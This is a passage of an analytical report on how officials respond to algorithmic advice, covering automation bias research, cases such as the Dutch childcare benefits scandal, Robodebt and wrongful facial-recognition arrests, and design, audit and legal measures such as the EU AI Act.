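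Private information, meaning relevant facts that the official has and the tool lacks, explains more of the contrast than anything else in these studies. Hotline workers had the caller's account and the full records, while the bail judges had a short report and a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. Among the judges, those who beat the algorithm also seem to have used better information. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The survey evidence is only suggestive, because judges may not know or admit what influences their decisions.

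Feedback is a less convincing explanation. Judges learn when people they release get into trouble, but never learn that someone they jailed would have been harmless, which could make them overcautious. Hotline workers get nearly the same one-sided feedback, since nobody investigates the calls they close, yet they still corrected many low scores. If judges learned much from experience, the better ones should also have served longer, but Angelova and colleagues found that they had similar years of experience to the others. The clearest difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

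Incentives seem to affect how often officials override algorithmic advice more than how well they choose. Allegheny's workers needed approval to reject mandatory labels but still rejected a third of them. ICE officers, whose supervisors had become more willing to reverse a release, almost never rejected advice to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed throughout.

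## Investigated failures

Agency records seldom show what an official knew when she followed a tool's advice. Inquiries, lawsuits and newspaper investigations often do, because someone has gone through a single file to establish who knew what and when. Investigators choose cases that ended badly, not ones where a detective checked an alibi and let the suspect go, so the cases show how a warning signal can fail to change a decision, but not how often. Many of the American cases rest on lawsuits that no court has decided yet. In most of these cases, unlike in vignette studies, the contrary fact never reached the person who decided.

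### A risk score without reasons

The Dutch tax office, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, and it may be why Dutch civil servants were so wary of algorithmic scores in the survey that followed.

The office used a risk classification model that scored benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. An official checked each high-scoring application by hand, but Amnesty International found that the official got no information about why the score was high.

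The official could still read the application, but she could not tell whether the high score came from an odd figure in the claim, which she could check, or from the applicant's nationality, which she should have discounted. Officials naturally respond to an unexplained high score by looking for something wrong, and a year of childcare paperwork probably contains at least one error.

A model that learns from past checks can also reproduce the checkers' habits. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two groups contain a mistake, and staff check 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. For every 1,000 applications in each group, they find 40 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, it will estimate that the first group makes mistakes four times as often. Whether the Dutch model went wrong in this way depends on how the tax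 office chose its examples. A news article in the AI Incident Database reports that people on the office's blacklist got higher scores, so staff suspicions did enter the scores by another route. An official who took such a score as independent support for the blacklist would have counted the same suspicion twice.

The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had misused nationality data in several ways. In May 2018 the office still held dual-nationality records on 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It also used nationality as an indicator in the risk model and to select people when looking for organised fraud. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the office €2.75 million in December 2021. BTW Media warns against generalising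 these findings to every individual file. For example, most of the 1.4 million people in the database may never have faced a check.

The model selected applications but did not decide them, and much of the harm came afterwards. The tax office read the law as requiring parents who could not account for part of their costs to repay the whole benefit. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) recounts that the country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against the parents. If the office had picked files at random, the same rule would still have ruined families over small mistakes, though without singling out people by nationality. Even an official who distrusted the score had little room for leniency once she found that a receipt was missing. The model therefore helps explain which families were harmed, but the severity of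 the harm came mostly from the law and its enforcement. Consistent with this, one parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and a later one described years of hardening fraud policy and failures by government, parliament and the courts.

The inquiries did not quickly change practice elsewhere in government. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority wrote that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

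### Facts that police did not check

Facial-recognition software searches a database of photographs for the closest matches to a face. Many American police departments have policies that treat a match only as a lead, which officers must corroborate. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 departments that use the software, and 23 of them released records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. In 15 of those 23, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Because this figure counts departments, it doesn't measure how common such arrests were, and departments with good records may differ from the rest. Some of the people arrested may have been guilty. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, and one of those four people had pleaded guilty.

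The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known. Fortune (2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored physical characteristics in three, and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Police more often failed to look for evidence than disregarded what they had found, and Skitka explained students' wrong actions in the flight simulator the same way.

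More recent cases follow the same pattern. Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent more than five months in jail. According to her complaint, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she lived about 1,200 miles away, had never been to North Dakota, and did not look like the woman on the surveillance video. The complaint also alleges that the detective never reviewed travel or financial records that would have placed her in Tennessee. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had the same facial recognition match but did not seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. West Fargo's decision would not have become known if Fargo had also declined to seek charges. Fargo's police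 and city government acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026.

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, whose police department was part of the Post's investigation. A detective ran the man's face through face recognition software and obtained a warrant for Alain Vizcay Osorio, who had been at work in Nebraska at the time. The legal news site Diario Judicial reports that the two men had different head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions. The detective's sworn complaint attributed the photograph only to "investigative tools", so a judge would not have known to ask about the software. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).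 At that stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's account of the facts was true.

### Facts that police explained away

In September 2023, software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driver's licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. A police officer had these documents in hand and telephoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and settle the man's identity with fingerprints. The officer treated the match as certain, so he took the conflicting licence as a sign of a second crime. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicles department.

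The match deserved much less confidence. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director testified that about 10% of its alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure near 50%. The director's figure gives odds of 9 to 1 that an alert is right. If 99% of people wrongly flagged by the software carried a convincing licence in another name, and only 1% of those rightly flagged did, the licence would be evidence of 99 to 1 against the match. That would leave odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance, that the officer had the banned man.

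The guard also described false alerts with similarity scores of 100%. The score is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. That probability also depends on how many lookalikes the database contains and whether the right person is in it. An officer who reads "100%" as certainty has misunderstood the advice before weighing it against other evidence. In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened. A detective who reviewed the arrest had already reached the same conclusion, but court records show that the department ordered her not to write a report.

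Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had several reasons to doubt a "93%" facial recognition match with Robert Dillon, whom they suspected of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in November 2023. An employee had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away, and a search of licence-plate readers found none of his vehicles near the town. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that Dillon told an officer by telephone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. None of these facts was conclusive, since a man can travel in someone else's car, but together they should have prompted more checks. The restaurant's records of the suspect's mobile order might have identified him. Prosecutors dropped the case after a lawyer for Dillon showed that Dillon had been at work.

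Accounts of the Dillon case differ on how much evidence there was. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) calls the match the only evidence against him, while WUWF reports that a restaurant employee had also picked his photograph from a line-up. If the photograph was in the line-up because of the match, the employee's identification was not independent evidence.

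### When the second signal depends on the first

The software chose the photograph because it resembled the offender, so a witness who picks it from a line-up does not independently confirm the match, even though the witness saw the offender and the software did not. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that police can in effect trick a witness this way: "Of course they're going to pick him."

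A witness's identification is weaker evidence when police found the suspect by searching a database for lookalikes. Suppose a witness picks the real offender's photograph 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because of a tip unrelated to his face, she might pick him 10% of the time. Her choice then favors guilt by 6 to 1 and raises an even chance of guilt to 86%. If police found the innocent man through a lookalike search, she might pick him 50% of the time. Her choice then favors guilt by only 1.2 to 1 and raises an even chance to 55%. She is equally honest and confident in both cases, so a detective could not tell the difference from her manner.

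A larger database is more likely to contain close lookalikes. The system in St. Louis searches more than 250,000 mug shots. If these showed 250,000 different people, and one person in 50,000 looked enough like the offender to fool a witness, the database would contain about five such people. If the offender is not in the database, every result is wrong.

Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups that police built around a match. Both are from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested. In other cases the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the two faces, which has the same flaw. A trained examiner in Michigan wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of search results and later described in detail how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's.

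In St. Louis, the police's confidence also influenced the line-up. The victim of an assault had a brain injury and told officers that he remembered very little. His uncertainty was the best warning signal the police had. The Post describes footage in which he put Christopher Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not accept this answer at once. When he wavered, one of them suggested that he imagine the two men in a stocking cap. He then chose Gatlin, and the detective immediately accepted the choice. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge who watched the footage in 2024 excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

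Courts do not always discount such evidence. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a match led them to put her photograph in a line-up and the victim picked her. In August 2025 a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit, finding that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest. White adds in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the officer did not immediately know of anything that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Osorio's lawsuit survived; the detective in that case had no witness. The two cases came before different courts at different stages, so the line-up may not explain the different outcomes, but it did give the Detroit officer a second piece of evidence.

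A single match can also be mistaken for agreement between agencies. Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after three Maryland counties sought her for bank fraud while she lived in Oklahoma. Someone on an email list for investigators had run a search and sent back her name. A bank investigator told the first county's police that the name came from facial recognition, but told the other two only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Those two police forces could easily have taken the first county's suspicion as further evidence, although the identification rested entirely on one search by an unnamed person.

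Facial recognition can lead police to the wrong person even when it identifies a face correctly. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 after software correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent footage of the wrong customer. In Jacksonville, deputies correctly identified a supermarket manager from photographs that a man had sent to an undercover officer posing as a child. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) found that the sender was an impersonator who had taken the pictures from the internet. Checking the faces more closely would only have made the police more confident. They needed evidence independent of the images, such as the time stamp on the bank's transaction or records of who was using the online account.

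### The alert that stayed cancelled on one screen

On October 20, 2025, police pointed guns at pupils outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because of a false alarm from Omnilert, the district's software, which searches camera images for guns and sends possible sightings to people for review. A 16-year-old had been eating crisps, and the software mistook something in his hand for a gun. The sequence below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the time of dispatch, which comes from the pupils' lawsuit as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

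| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police officer review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the search of the student. The district, the company and the lawsuit all place it before the search, and their order is better supported.

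The reviewers carried out their oversight duties within two minutes. An auditor who read only the software's log would have counted the evening as a success.

The state's inspector general for education found that the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled, The Baltimore Banner reported. She had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, and the inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could miss the cancellation message. She may therefore have missed it because she was checking the picture more closely. This account relies partly on what she told investigators. The pupils' lawsuit instead claims that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. The remedy depends on which account is right, because a clearer notice would help a principal who missed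 the cancellation but not one who disagreed with it.

Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, although the district's procedure left the decision to its safety staff. Each extra recipient could act on the alert without knowing its current status. According to the lawsuit, the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it. A screenshot does not update when somebody cancels the alert. The officers arrived in response to a school official's report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which had begun as the software's guess. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes how several officers looked at the image afterwards and thought the object looked more like a bag.

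Fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required police, so even an uncancelled alert was very probably false. A principal could still reasonably take it seriously if she thought missing a real gun was more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, though sending armed officers running towards teenagers can also get someone killed. But before deciding whether to send police, she could have contacted the safety office, as the district's procedure told administrators to do, and a short call would have revealed the cancellation.

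### Warnings that reached the organisation

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the warnings concerned the method itself, so they applied to every case. The Department of Human Services took benefit recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported. For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in a six-month job and honestly claim benefits for the other six months, when she earns nothing. Averaging her income over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows a debt she does not owe. The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or roughly $2,000 each.

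A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, traced the warnings back to the planning stage. In November 2014 lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commission found no evidence that anybody passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. However, Social Services did raise concerns with Human Services, and in January 2015 Human Services told its own minister that the law might need to change. Within Human Services, an assistant director had objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director shared those reservations but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

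Once the scheme was running, people appealed to a tribunal, and some of its rulings rejected debts based on averaging. Each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, but its reasoning applied to everyone whose debt the department had calculated in the same way. The Commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and carried on averaging. The Canberra Times explains that this drew little attention because the tribunal's first-level decisions would have become public only if a department had appealed. The departments accepted the individual rulings without appealing, so the decisions stayed private.

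*‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017 lawyers at Social Services sought new advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. By then the government had been collecting debts based on averaging for some time, and admitting that the method was unlawful would have called all of them into question. A caseworker who doubts one fraud score does not face a comparable consequence. The government lost in the Federal Court in 2019 and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the robodebt scheme's victims the next year.

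Automation bias among frontline staff explains little of this, because the scheme did not depend on an official checking each debt against the evidence. Macdonald reports that some public servants told the Commission they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some of them left the service. The Commission recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes and better ways for them to give feedback. An employee who recognised a false debt could at best try to correct it for one person. Only people far above her could decide to stop the averaging, and another department had held legal advice against it since 2014.

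## Designing tools, routines and rules

To help officials respond better to warning signals, an agency can change what their screens show, how staff organise their work, or the rules they must follow. A clearer cancellation notice might have kept armed police away from Kenwood High School, but changing what officials saw on screen would not have stopped Robodebt.

Any measure that makes officials quicker to reject wrong advice is likely to make them quicker to reject right advice too. Suppose a tool gives 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and a redesigned screen leads officials to reject 2 more of the wrong ones and 3 more of the right ones. Officials now catch more of the tool's errors but make one more mistake overall. Tests of such measures often report only how many of the tool's errors officials catch.

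Few of the tests involved officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, all of which gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Of the nine studies that did find the bias, five used online workers with little stake in the answers. Laboratory tests may therefore overstate the bias that occurs in practice. But the Los Angeles caseworkers answered questions from their own field and still followed many wrong suggestions.

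### Explanations

An explanation should help an official see whether the advice rests on something she knows to be wrong. One-sentence explanations had no significant effect on Dutch police officers' trust in a tool. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025) tested much fuller explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. Participants chose where police should patrol, using notes such as a diary entry about where earlier offenders had fled. They then saw an AI system's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw text, a graphic or both, covering the system's confidence, the weight of each factor and a similar past case.

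No kind of explanation made people better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Officers who saw both text and a graphic reported more trust in the system, about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 compared with 41 for other officers, but they did not make better decisions. Members of the public found the graphic useful, with or without text, but it did not improve their decisions either.

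The officers' results are little more than anecdote, because each of the four groups had only three people. The public sample is a fairer test, but the task gave explanations little chance to help. In five of the eight rounds, either the notes or the AI system was right and the other was wrong. In three of those five, the researchers had rated the two as equally trustworthy, so even a careful reader had little basis for choosing between them. An explanation is most useful when it exposes a mistake that someone can check, like the false zeros in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool.

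In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues broke each applicant's grade into parts on the screen, so professionals using the biased tool could see that it rewarded men and penalised women. They still followed it as often as others followed the fair tool. In another experiment, described by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

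Explanations can also do harm. Mehrotra and colleagues cite several studies in which technically sound explanations led people to trust a system too much. An agency may still owe an explanation to the person affected, who cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but it should not count that explanation as protection against its own staff's mistakes.

### Showing uncertainty

Officials can use a tool's confidence figures to decide which recommendations to check first. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. It rates 60 of the 100 as 90% likely to be right and the other 40 as 65% likely, and both figures are accurate. The 40 with the lower rating then contain 14 of the 20 errors. An official with time to check 40 files would find all 14 by checking those, but only about 8 errors by picking files at random.

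This works only if the figure is the probability that the advice is right. The "100%" on false alerts at the Reno casino instead measured how alike two faces were.

The Delft experiment presented the confidence figures together with the rest of the explanation, so it can't isolate their effect. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested such figures separately in 2020, with online participants who predicted people's incomes. Seeing the figures brought participants' trust closer to the system's actual reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the system lacks. Officials often have such knowledge, so the figures might help them more. But a modest figure might also lead officials to reject more good advice, even though a recommendation with a 65% chance of being right is still the better choice unless they have evidence against it.

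### Deciding before seeing the advice

If an official must enter her own decision before seeing the tool's advice, she has to form a view of the file. The agency also gets a record of any disagreement between her and the tool, which most logs lack.

The best-known test of designs that force people to think is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Mehrotra and colleagues. It compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for instance, made people decide first or wait for the advice. The participants, members of the public doing a nutrition task, accepted wrong advice less often with the forcing designs but liked them less. The field trial in Fribourg recorded every caseworker's forecast first, so it could not measure the effect of doing so.

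The drawback of having people answer before they see the advice is that they tend to defend an answer once they have given it. Answering first might have kept many of the Los Angeles caseworkers from accepting a wrong suggestion on the easy food-assistance questions. On the hard ones, most would have committed themselves to a mistake just before seeing a better answer from the chatbot.

An agency could therefore ask staff for a first decision only in the kinds of cases they handle well and in a random tenth of all cases. The random tenth would be enough to estimate how often staff and the tool disagree.

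### Contrary evidence beside the score

Showing contrary evidence next to the score means officials do not have to search for it. The main support for this design comes from comparing two experiments. Dutch school-board participants saw such evidence and mostly rejected the score, while Los Angeles caseworkers had to rely on memory. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the Dutch one also suggests that officials shown contrary evidence may reject correct scores, since most participants rejected one that was probably right.

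A person or a program must also choose which evidence to show. Suppose caseworkers reading files themselves find 40% of the documents that contradict the tool, and new software finds 70% and displays them in a panel. If the caseworkers keep reading, and the two miss documents independently, together they will find 82%. If the caseworkers take an empty panel to mean a clean file and stop reading, that falls to 70%. The panel should at least list the documents the software could not read, since these may well include a scanned letter from an employer.

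### The effort of disagreeing

The *International AI Safety Report* cites a finding that people correct AI less when correcting takes more work. The finding comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), and the full results are less alarming than that summary. The study recruited 2,784 participants online in the United States. Each checked ten figures on greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had planted all the figures, right and wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct value.

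People who had to type a value accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so accuracy could avoid falling only if needless corrections fell by more percentage points than missed errors rose. If people responded in the same way to a tool that was right nine times in ten, having to type a value would raise their accuracy but leave more of the tool's errors uncorrected.

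Participants in the study who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, but more than half of the suggestions were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so an agency that picked sceptics to oversee a very accurate tool could end up with more mistakes.

Participants' knowledge mattered far more than how much they had to type. They caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. In one table, the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules, and only 21% of participants left it unchanged. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

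In many agencies, agreeing with a tool takes one click, while an override requires a written reason and sometimes a supervisor's approval. This extra work will probably reduce both good and bad overrides. It makes sense if staff mostly override badly, as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did, but not if they often catch real faults, as Allegheny's hotline workers did. Agencies could instead require the extra work for the harmful decision. For example, a benefits office could require a written reason whenever an official stops someone's payments, whether or not the tool recommended it. Officials could then no longer stop payments just by agreeing with the tool.

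### Training on errors

In another of Skitka's flight-simulator experiments, published in 2000, students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer of the computer's wrong instructions, but they were no better at noticing events when the computer gave no alert. Students working in pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, which suggests that rules relying on a second reviewer may not reduce these errors.

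Letting people experience an automated aid's failures may help more than warning them that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Beck and colleagues began half of their participants' sessions with three wrong figures in a row, but this did not change how participants treated the later figures, perhaps because many did not realise that the first three were wrong.

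Neither simulator experiment involved officials. The obvious material for officials' exercises is their own tool's past mistakes, in files where the right decision later became clear. The exercises should also include correct recommendations in a realistic proportion, or staff may learn to reject advice by default. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether the advice or their own choices had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

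### Telling officials that they must justify their decisions

People who know beforehand that they will have to defend a decision may examine the evidence more carefully. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in a flight simulator. Making students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias.

Results for professionals are less encouraging. In Mosier and colleagues' study of airline pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable. It is much harder for an agency to make staff feel responsible for their decisions than to require them to account for those decisions.

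Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a test closer to a government setting. They repeated their school-board experiment, but told a random group of participants in advance that they would be accountable for the decision, to see whether this reduced selective adherence. They describe the design in a conference abstract but report no result there. Even a clear result could be hard to interpret, because the earlier experiments found little consistent selective adherence to reduce.

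Accountability could also backfire. If a supervisor can see the score, the easiest decision to defend may be the one that matches it. The judges in Kentucky and the caseworkers in Fribourg both seem to have responded to this pressure. An agency could reduce that pressure by asking officials to explain how they weighed the evidence in the file, including when they agreed with the tool.

### Time, blame and reporting faults

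Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies oversight of government algorithms, said in 2025 that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule". Suppose a caseworker has seven hours for 40 files and needs 25 minutes to read each one properly. She can read 16 and must decide the other 24 in the remaining 20 minutes. If the agency still promises that a person reviews every recommendation, it leaves her to choose which 24 people get no real review. The agency could instead make that choice openly by sending her the recommendations that are doubtful or would do the most harm if wrong.

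Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestion when they had less time. In their own experiment, participants who took longer caught more wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. Participants chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an agency gave its staff more time.

Researchers have done less direct testing of protection from blame than of any change to the screen. An agency could promise in a written policy to judge every decision by what the file contained at the time, whether or not the decision followed the tool. Staff's belief in that promise would depend on how the agency treats the first person who relies on it.

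Officials also need a way to report faults that is separate from the override button, because an override changes one case and leaves the tool as it was. Counting the reports makes them more useful. If a tool normally attracts two fault reports per 1,000 cases and staff file nine in a week with 1,000 cases, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in 4,000, assuming that staff report independently. The person who receives the reports needs the power to suspend the tool, unlike Robodebt's critics, who could raise concerns but could not stop the averaging.

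Planted test cases can show whether staff would notice an error. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A benefits office could put invented files with wrong recommendations into the queue, tell staff that it does so, and intercept the decisions before they reach anyone. The results would be more reliable for a whole office than for one official. If an official catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 72%, whereas catching 100 of 200 across an office narrows the range to about 43% to 57%. The office should also plant difficult cases in which the tool is right, so that staff can't get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation.

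### An audit of conflicting cases

Planted cases are artificial, so an agency also needs to examine real ones. Auditors can find every override in a log, but to find cases in which an official followed the advice despite contrary evidence, they have to read a sample of the cases in which officials agreed with the tool.

Suppose officials handle 10,000 cases in a year, follow the tool in 9,700 and override it in 300. Auditors draw one in 20 of the followed cases (485 files) and half of the overridden ones (150 files). Two reviewers read each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without seeing the advice or what the official decided, because a score could influence them too. They write down the decision they think best and the evidence on each side. A colleague then compares their notes with the tool's recommendation and the official's decision.

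In 435 of the followed cases, the reviewers find no serious evidence against the advice. The rest of the sample looks like this.

| What the official did | Evidence against the advice? | Reviewers' verdict | Files in sample | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Yes | Right to follow | 30 | 600 |
| Followed | Yes | Wrong to follow | 20 | 400 |
| Overrode | Yes | Right to override | 80 | 160 |
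| Overrode | Yes | Wrong to override | 40 | 80 |
| Overrode | No | Right to override | 5 | 10 |
| Overrode | No | Wrong to override | 25 | 50 |

Officials overrode the tool in 3% of all cases, but in 19% of those where its advice conflicted with other warning signals (240 of 1,240). They should have overridden it in 560 of these conflicting cases and did so in 160, or 29%. They should have followed it in the other 680 and did so in 600, or 88%. They therefore followed the tool too often, but their overrides still helped. They decided 760 of the conflicting cases correctly, compared with 680 if they had always followed the tool.

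An audit of overrides alone would have found that 170 of 300 were right, but it would have missed an estimated 400 cases in which officials followed bad advice. That estimate rests on only 20 files, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 230 to 570. The agency could narrow the range by reading more of the cases in which officials followed the advice.

The 20 files can also help the agency choose a remedy if its log records which documents officials opened. Suppose that in 14 files, the official never opened the document that contradicted the tool. Those officials needed more time, or a screen that displayed the evidence. In the other 6, the officials opened the document and followed the tool anyway, so the agency should ask whether they misunderstood the evidence or were afraid to disagree. The 60 overrides without contrary evidence are a separate problem, because 50 of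 them were mistakes. Before calling those officials wrong, reviewers should check whether any of them knew something they did not write down.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will treat most tools that help decide on benefits, policing, migration or court cases as "high-risk". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the amended text. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

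These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now need only take measures to support that understanding.

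Agencies that use high-risk systems will have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These rules cover several of the measures above, but they set no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch. The general logging rules also do not expressly require a record of whether the official agreed with the advice or what contrary evidence was in the file, so an agency could comply and still be unable to carry out the audit.

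The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Two people comparing the same pair of photographs may well make the same mistake, as the American line-ups suggest. A further rule addresses that problem more directly by barring police who use such a system on recorded images from making a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

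A warning about automation bias may do little by itself. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals used the biased tool as readily as the fair one despite a warning about discrimination. But everyone who used the biased tool got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect. Although Article 14 names only automation bias, the participants' main failing was the opposite error of ignoring good advice. They followed so little of it that having a tool did not raise their earnings. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and conclude that overseers need clear guidance on when to override and that agencies must monitor the results.

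An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore cover some decision-support tools even though an official makes the final decision, and how closely officials follow a tool could help determine whether its use is lawful.

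In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule with one that treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement". The country's data protection regulator had already said in 2020 guidance that reviewers must play an active part and have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages.

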